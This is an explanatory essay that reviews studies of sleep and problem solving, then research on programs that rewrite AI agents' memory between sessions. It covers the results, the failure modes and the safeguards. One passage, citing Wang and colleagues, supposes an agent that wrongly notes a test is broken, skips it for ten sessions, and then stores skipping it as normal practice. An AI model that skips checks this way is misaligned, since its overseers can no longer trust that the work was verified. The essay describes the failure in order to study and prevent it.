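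Westerberg and colleagues showed 58 people eight problems with their solutions, then gave them eight new problems, each with the same underlying solution as one of the first eight. Participants solved about 60 per cent of the new problems straight away. They then either napped in the laboratory or stayed awake outside it during a two-hour break, before trying the remaining problems again. Those who had napped solved 43 per cent of these, and those who had stayed awake solved 15 per cent. Each person had only about three problems left, so the averages were roughly 1.3 and 0.5 solutions per person.

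Both groups remembered the earlier solutions equally well, so better memory for them doesn't explain the result. The nappers also rated the two sets of problems as more similar than the waking group did, as expected if sleep had helped them notice the connection. People who spent longer in REM sleep solved more problems, but the researchers didn't control how much REM sleep they had. They also excluded six people from the nap group who slept for less than ten minutes, which may have left that group with better sleepers than the waking group despite random assignment.

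### Sounds for some puzzles and not others

People who sleep before a test also differ from those who stay awake in other ways, such as how tired they are and when they take the test. The sleepers may also try harder because they expect sleep to help. *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving* (Sanders, Osburn and colleagues, 2019) avoided these problems by comparing puzzles instead of people.

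Their 57 participants worked on puzzles in the evening, each with its own piece of music, until they had failed to solve six. They then slept at home wearing a forehead sensor. When it detected slow-wave sleep, a computer quietly played the music for three of the six puzzles. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which three the computer had chosen. In the morning, participants tried all six again, and on another evening they repeated the procedure with new puzzles.

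People solved 31.7 per cent of the puzzles whose music had played during the night and 20.5 per cent of the others (p = 0.002). Each person tried both sets on the same morning and was equally rested for both, so the difference must come from the music's effect overnight. The music contained no hints, and the researchers excluded any sound that a participant remembered hearing. The benefit was about two extra solutions for every three people over two nights. As in the other studies, people didn't wake up with the answers. Their solutions came evenly throughout the four minutes they had for each puzzle.

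This is the best evidence that what happens in the brain during sleep can affect whether a person solves a problem. It doesn't show that a night's sleep is better than a day awake, because everyone slept. As in the memory experiments with sounds, the music may have made people more likely to solve some puzzles and less likely to solve others.

### Trying to solve puzzles in dreams

Ken Paller worked on both that study and a similar one on dreams. In *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people, nearly all of whom often had lucid dreams, in which the sleeper knows they are dreaming. Participants went to bed with four unsolved puzzles, and during REM sleep the researchers played the sounds paired with two of them. Participants who heard a sound in a dream were to work on its puzzle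 and signal this by sniffing twice.

The sounds did make people dream about the chosen puzzles more often than the others. In the morning, participants solved 30 per cent of the chosen puzzles and 22 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This gap of 8 percentage points is close to the 11 points in the larger study, so the experiment can't show whether sounds work less well in REM sleep than in slow-wave sleep.

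Konkoly and colleagues then looked at only the 12 people who had dreamed more about the chosen puzzles than about the others. These people solved 40 per cent of the chosen puzzles and 20 per cent of the rest. This comparison is weaker than the original because the researchers thought of it after seeing the data and selected people by how they had responded to the sounds. Participants as a whole were also more likely to solve a puzzle if they had dreamed about it, but a puzzle already on someone's mind might both enter their dreams and be easier to solve.

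Deliberate effort in dreams, such as asking a dream version of the experimenter for the solution, didn't seem to help. People solved only 1 of the 9 puzzles they had dreamed about while lucid, compared with 6 of 13 from ordinary dreams.

Researchers can also suggest a topic to people who are falling asleep. Konkoly and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Horowitz and colleagues in which people focused on trees before sleep and then dreamed about them. They later did better on creative tasks about trees than people who had thought about trees while awake or had napped without a topic. But they had started thinking about trees before they fell asleep, so the dreams may not be why they did better.

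### Which problems are worth sleeping on?

Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of sleep and insight or creativity. The closest, by Liu and colleagues, covers breaks in general. The evidence on sleep comes from small trials, most with 14 to 30 people per group, and their results link the benefit to different sleep stages. Lacaux and colleagues found a benefit from N1, Löwe and colleagues from N2, Beijamini and colleagues from slow-wave sleep, and Westerberg and colleagues from REM sleep. When a small study examines several stages, one of them can easily correlate with success by chance.

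The evidence that sleep helps people discover solutions is strongest for hidden rules in material they have already practised. A 2019 review by Lerner and Gluck, cited by Löwe and colleagues, also concludes that sleep is most useful for extracting such rules. Sleep may help with analogies too, since both tasks require noticing what several remembered examples have in common. But the evidence is mixed even for hidden rules, because the largest study using the number-reduction task found no benefit from sleep.

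Sleep has not reliably helped with riddles, anagrams or magic tricks, which usually require people to drop a wrong assumption or find a particular answer. However, the experiments with music used much the same kind of puzzle. Konkoly and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful studies gave people too many problems at once, ten or more, for sleep to help with any of them. That can't be the whole explanation, since Westerberg's participants had 16 problems and still did better after a nap.

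An engineer who has compared dozens of crash reports without finding the pattern therefore has some reason to hope that sleep will help. For an engineer stuck on a single fault because of a wrong assumption, a night away may still help by letting the assumption fade and restoring concentration, but there is little evidence that sleep itself produces the solution.

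## Rewriting an agent's memory between sessions

An AI agent's operators can use a night's pause to run a program that revises the agent's notes, though the pause by itself does nothing for the agent. Researchers and companies have built several such programs, often naming them after sleep or dreams.

### From transcripts to new notes

Suppose a programming agent saves notes while working with a team. On Monday it notes that the team writes dates with the day first. On Wednesday it saves the same fact in other words. On Friday the team switches to dates with the year first, and the agent adds a third note. A later session that loads all three notes gets two that repeat each other and contradict the third.

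In offline memory rewriting, a program collects an agent's notes and transcripts between sessions and passes them to a language model. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated rules and deletes details that no longer matter. It can also add a pattern that no single session revealed, such as tests failing whenever someone renames a file. The next session loads the new notes. Offline rewriting covers many sessions and happens while nobody is waiting, unlike compaction, which summarises one run so that the run can continue.

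Most methods change only the agent's stored notes, so anyone can read them, correct a line or restore an old copy. Other methods train the model on its experience, which changes its weights. What the model learns that way takes up no room in the context window, but nobody can simply read it or delete one mistaken fact.

### Working ahead of the question

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, had models prepare for questions about a text before anyone asked them. Their method has two steps:

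S(c) → c′

T(q, c′) → a

In the first step, S, the model rewrites the text c as c′, adding whatever it can infer. In the second step, T, it uses c′ to produce an answer a to the question q.

The researchers split maths problems into a background, which the model saw in advance, and a question. One background describes a game in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question asks how many stacks of up to 2,024 tokens let the second player win. Before seeing the question, a model can work out that the second player wins if the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by five.

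Models that prepared before a question arrived needed about a fifth as much computing to answer it with the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 per cent on school-level problems and 18 per cent on competition problems.

The fivefold saving excludes the tokens used for preparation, so the method is worthwhile only if several questions share a text. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens without preparation and 200 with it, and the preparation takes 20,000. Lin and colleagues give a token ten times the weight if a user is waiting for it, so an unprepared answer counts as 10,000 weighted tokens. With preparation, a single question counts as 22,000, but ten questions average 4,000 each. In their own experiment, preparation reduced the weighted average per question by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared a text.

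Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the text. When models could use plenty of computing to answer the question, they often did slightly better without preparation, perhaps because the prepared text contained distracting material. The same happened in a test on software projects, where preparation saved at most a third of the tokens.

### Dreaming as a product

Anthropic offers a commercial version, called "dreaming", for Managed Agents, its service for running agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced it in May. According to Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation, each dream takes one memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions as input, and usually runs for minutes to a few hours. It produces a second memory store and leaves the first unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. The feature is still a research preview.

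The evidence that dreaming helps comes from Harvey, an Anthropic customer that makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey reports that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its own tests, so they must have completed at most about 17 per cent of the tasks before. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or separate the effect of dreaming from the effect of having any memory at all.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives two other customer figures, both for memory without dreaming. The retailer Rakuten reports 97 per cent fewer first-pass errors, and Wisedocs, which processes documents, reports 30 per cent faster checking. These are also the companies' own figures, with no description of how they measured them.

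### Auto-Dreamer

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, trained a model to rewrite notes instead of relying on instructions alone. They borrowed the division between fast learning and slow integration from complementary learning systems, the theory of memory that the bird example illustrated. The procedure has four steps:

1. After each session, a language model writes short notes and links each one to the transcript it came from. It doesn't look at older notes.
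2. Every eight or ten sessions, the program selects a set of notes, R, from the whole memory, B. R contains the notes written since the last rewrite and any older notes the agent used in that time.
3. A second model, the consolidator, searches the notes, opens the linked transcripts where necessary and writes a replacement set, S.
4. The program removes R and inserts S, so the new memory is (B \ R) ∪ S. All other notes stay as they were.

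This system drops any selected note unless the consolidator writes its content again, which keeps the memory small. Most memory systems instead keep a note until a model deletes it.

To train the consolidator, the researchers had it write several alternative sets of notes from the same sessions, then tested an agent with each set. The reward was:

r = U(S) + α[U(S) − U(S′)]

U(S) is the agent's average score with all the notes, U(S′) is its average score after the program hides some of them at random, and α sets how much the difference, U(S) − U(S′), counts. Suppose the agent scores 60 with all the notes. If the hidden notes were useful, the score might fall to 50, making the difference 10. If they were duplicates, the score stays at 60 and the difference is 0. If they were misleading, the score might rise to 65, making the difference −5.

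Ye and colleagues compared the method with nine other memory systems on three sets of simulated tasks. The table shows success rates, with the final size of the memory in brackets:

| Tasks | No memory | Best other system | Auto-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 28.7% | 34.1% (80,918 tokens) | 41.1% (6,947 tokens) |
| Household tasks | 30.8% | 58.4% (62,947 tokens) | 60.2% (10,954 tokens) |
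| Using websites | 44.6% | 52.0% (890 tokens) | 52.3% (927 tokens) |

The only large gain in success was on the science experiments, the kind of task the consolidator had trained on. On the websites, a simpler system did almost as well with a slightly smaller memory. The same procedure with an untrained consolidator also kept the memory small, but it succeeded in only 31.4 per cent of the science experiments. This suggests that the memory stays small because the procedure replaces whole sets of notes, while most of the extra success comes from training.

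On the science tasks, rewriting the memory after ten sessions worked better than rewriting it after every session, probably because one session contains too little evidence of a pattern. It also worked better than waiting for 20 sessions, perhaps because the consolidator then had too much to process.

The trained consolidator sometimes generalised too far. In one household task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The untrained consolidator had kept more details about where things were, but the trained one had replaced them with general advice on how to examine objects, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk.

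### Changing the weights instead

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the model itself. Some blocks of the model's weights change often and hold recent information, while others change rarely. Before overwriting a fast-changing block, the model calculates the new weights without applying them. It then adds a small set of weights to the next, slower block and trains only those until the changed model gives much the same outputs as the old one. It applies the update only after this training. The older weights in the slower block stay fixed during the training, which is meant to prevent new lessons from damaging old ones, as the lesson on penguins damaged the prediction for robins.

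In a second stage, also called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about what it has learned. It mixes in a randomly chosen part of its own network, so that unrelated knowledge can enter the text. The researchers train a copy of the model on each selected text and reward the model for texts that improve the copy's results.

One experiment tested whether models could answer questions about passages they had studied but could no longer see:

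| Method | After 1 passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passages alone | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method with self-written practice texts | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep method without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the practice texts, which SEAL already used. The sleep method adds only two or three percentage points to SEAL's results. On competition maths, it raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent on one year's problems, but only from 68.1 to 69.0 per cent on the next year's. In a test with only eight abstract puzzles and a very small model, it solved 80 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for SEAL.

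### How repeated rewriting damages good notes

Rewriting can also make an agent worse than it would be with no memory. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve every time. The model wrote notes based on the correct solutions. When it revised the notes after every puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 53 per cent after ten rounds. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote notes on all the solutions at once. The abstract gives 54 per cent as the failure rate, but in the detailed results that is roughly the success rate.

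More capable systems also declined when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 solved 78 per cent of a larger set of puzzles without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80 per cent and fell to 68 per cent after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40 per cent without memory, peaked at 58 per cent with it, and fell to 48 per cent, so its notes still helped at the end, but less than at the peak.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted how GPT-5.4 could update its notes:

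| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, edit and delete notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Use the original records instead of notes | 76.6% |

The researchers call editing the most damaging step. Forbidding edits while still allowing deletions raised accuracy by 21 points. But hiding the old notes from a model that could only add new ones raised it by 20 points, so the influence of earlier notes seems to matter about as much. Even the best notes produced worse results than the original records.

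These results seem to conflict with Auto-Dreamer's success, perhaps because its consolidator was trained for the job, could reread the transcripts and waited for several sessions to accumulate. But Ye and colleagues did not include a plain store of transcripts in their comparison, so their results don't show that rewritten notes are better than the originals. Transcripts can't be the whole solution either, because they eventually outgrow the context window.

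Some of the notes were also too specific. After many rounds on one type of puzzle, the agent could still solve the puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations. In machine learning, this is called overfitting, and one theory is that people dream to prevent it.

### Hoel's theory of dreams

Hoel (2020) argues in *The Overfitted Brain* that a brain risks learning recent experience too exactly. For example, a person who has driven only one route to work may know every turn but be lost when a road closes. Hoel proposes that the strangeness of dreams counteracts this, because distorted versions of experience help the brain learn what holds more generally.

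Engineers do something similar when they train neural networks on noisy copies of their data. Suppose a program predicts a value y by multiplying an input x by a weight w. If random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of σ² is added to x, the average squared error becomes:

(y − wx)² + σ²w²

The first term is the ordinary error. The second grows with w, so training now favours a smaller weight, and small changes in the input change the prediction less. In a more flexible program, the same penalty produces a smooth curve through the data instead of one that swings wildly to hit every point.

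The theory predicts that losing dreams should harm people's ability to generalise more than their ability to memorise. The word-list experiments suggest that sleep strengthens what related memories have in common, but ordinary replay could do that without distortion. A later review, *REM refines and rescues memory representations*, compares Hoel's theory with Francis Crick's proposal that people dream to forget, with REM sleep weakening the less relevant parts of memories.

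### Zou's test with an AI agent

In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested whether distortion helps an agent that rewrites its notes every night. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long, and revised its notes from the transcript after each day. The size limit on the notes rose from 19,500 tokens after the first night to 117,000 after the tenth, so the agent had to leave out most of the details.

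Before some of the rewrites, Zou altered 5, 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the messages in one of two ways. The first replaced real details with plausible but wrong ones. For example, a question about which US state produces the most peaches became one about cherries, or a message from an earlier day replaced the original. The second replaced or interrupted messages with passages or words from *Moby-Dick*. There were ten conditions in all, eight with altered messages, one with a clean rewrite and one with no rewrite. Zou ran each on three conversation histories, for a total of 30 runs.

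After the tenth night, the agent answered 84 questions about each history. These are the average shares it got right:

| Messages altered | False details | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean rewrite) | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

Without any rewrite, the agent got 14 per cent right. It had only the most recent messages that fitted within the limit, about 9 per cent of the ten days. The comparison therefore shows that choosing what to keep is better than keeping whatever came last, but not that notes are better than searchable transcripts.

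To test generalisation, Zou gave each history 12 facts about the user that the agent would have to apply to new tasks. One user, for example, only ever had about 15 minutes at a time and had once left a plant half repotted. An agent that had learned this should split a later task into short parts. After clean rewrites, the agent acted on 64 per cent of the facts in tasks similar to the original conversations and 53 per cent in different ones. With altered transcripts, it acted on 53 to 64 per cent in similar tasks and 36 to 44 per cent in different ones. No kind or amount of alteration helped, although with only 12 facts per history the test could have missed a small benefit.

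Zou does not consider this a fair test of Hoel's theory. The theory concerns a learner that knows the world mainly from its own daily experience, whereas Claude had read an enormous amount of text before the experiment. It could recognise a passage about whaling as out of place and ignore it. Zou checked one run with 40 per cent random text, and its memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted and nothing from *Moby-Dick*. Claude probably also used general abilities it already had to apply the facts. Its weights never changed, so the noise could not act on them as it does in the formula. Zou suggests testing a small model trained only on the simulated days, or setting the days in an invented world where strange events are harder to dismiss.

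### How a mistake becomes a stored fact

The main danger of rewriting memory is that a plausible error looks like any other fact and can displace the correct one. Many answers appeared in more than one message. When false details had altered some of these messages but left at least one intact, the agent answered only 40 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 75 per cent after a clean rewrite. With random text, which a model can discard as obvious nonsense, it answered 79 per cent correctly.

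A new session normally frees an agent from its earlier mistakes, but a mistake saved in memory is loaded again every time. Ye and colleagues describe an agent that had to select the animal with the longest lifespan. Its memory contained an incorrect note to choose both the adult and the baby elephant. The agent produced a garbled command based on the note, received an error message and tried 16 more times without changing its approach.

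The design of the rewriting step can make this worse. Lin and colleagues' prompt instructs the model, when uncertain, to "state the most likely new facts that would replace the old facts". If the note doesn't record that these facts were a guess, the agent can't tell in later sessions.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) explains why deleting a false note may not be enough. Suppose an agent wrongly notes that a test is broken and should be skipped, then skips it in the next ten sessions. The next memory rewrite draws on ten transcripts in which the agent skipped the test without trouble, and adds a note that skipping it is normal practice. If someone now deletes the first note, the second remains, and so do the transcripts that could produce a third. The researchers found patterns consistent with this cycle, but only as correlations.

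Even rare errors add up over many rewrites. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) describes a system that checks every update to a memory. After training, 8.08 per cent of its updates left out something important, 0.14 per cent distorted a fact and 0.01 per cent invented one. If the errors are independent, a rate of 0.14 per cent gives a 75 per cent chance of at least one distorted fact in 1,000 updates. The true rate may be higher, because GPT-4o-mini, the older model that judged the updates, may have missed some plausible mistakes.

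### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-supported safeguard is to keep the original records. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents that could choose what to store mostly kept the records and generally did better than agents that had to turn everything into notes. Wang and colleagues had agents use stored transcripts to write advice for each new task, then discard the advice afterwards. One model, Llama-4-Scout, completed 54.7 per cent of household tasks this way, compared with 26.7 per cent when it stored the advice. The difference was much smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, which completed 96.0 per cent compared with 92.7 per cent. Transcripts can still pass on mistakes, because they record what an agent did whether or not it was right.

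According to Anthropic, developers using its system can see which agent and session a memory came from, return to an earlier version and remove content from the history. After a dream, the system keeps the old memory store and a transcript of the dream. These features help someone who already knows that a note is wrong, but neither announcement gives figures on how often reviewers find errors.

False notes are hard to find because they can be as readable as true ones. A reviewer has no reason to suspect a wrong date unless they open the original message. People who review many changes by agents also tend to approve more of them over time. Linking each note to its source, as in Auto-Dreamer, at least makes checking quick, and a program could require that check for any note that would change a date, a price or a safety rule.

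### How far the comparison with sleep goes

Memory rewriting resembles sleep in that both happen when no new work is coming in and both can draw on many episodes at once. A rewriting program can therefore find patterns that no single session shows, much as sleep may help people find a rule hidden in many examples. The results with Auto-Dreamer support waiting for several sessions before looking for such patterns.

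But an agent can keep working while its memory is rewritten. In Anthropic's system, a rewrite, called a dream, runs as a separate job on a copy of the memory, so the agent can continue using the old version. When a rewrite is needed depends on how much the agent has done rather than on a daily rhythm. An agent may need one after handling 50 sessions in a morning but needs none after a month of being idle.

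Imitating sleep more closely has no proven advantage. Zou told the model to consolidate memories as people do in sleep, for example by keeping what was emotional or surprising, but did not compare this with plainer instructions. The agent also formed none of the false memories that people form after studying lists of related words, because it could read the lists in its notes.

The most useful difference between a rewriting program and a sleeping brain is that the program can check a note before saving it. It can open the original message, run the test again or ask the user.
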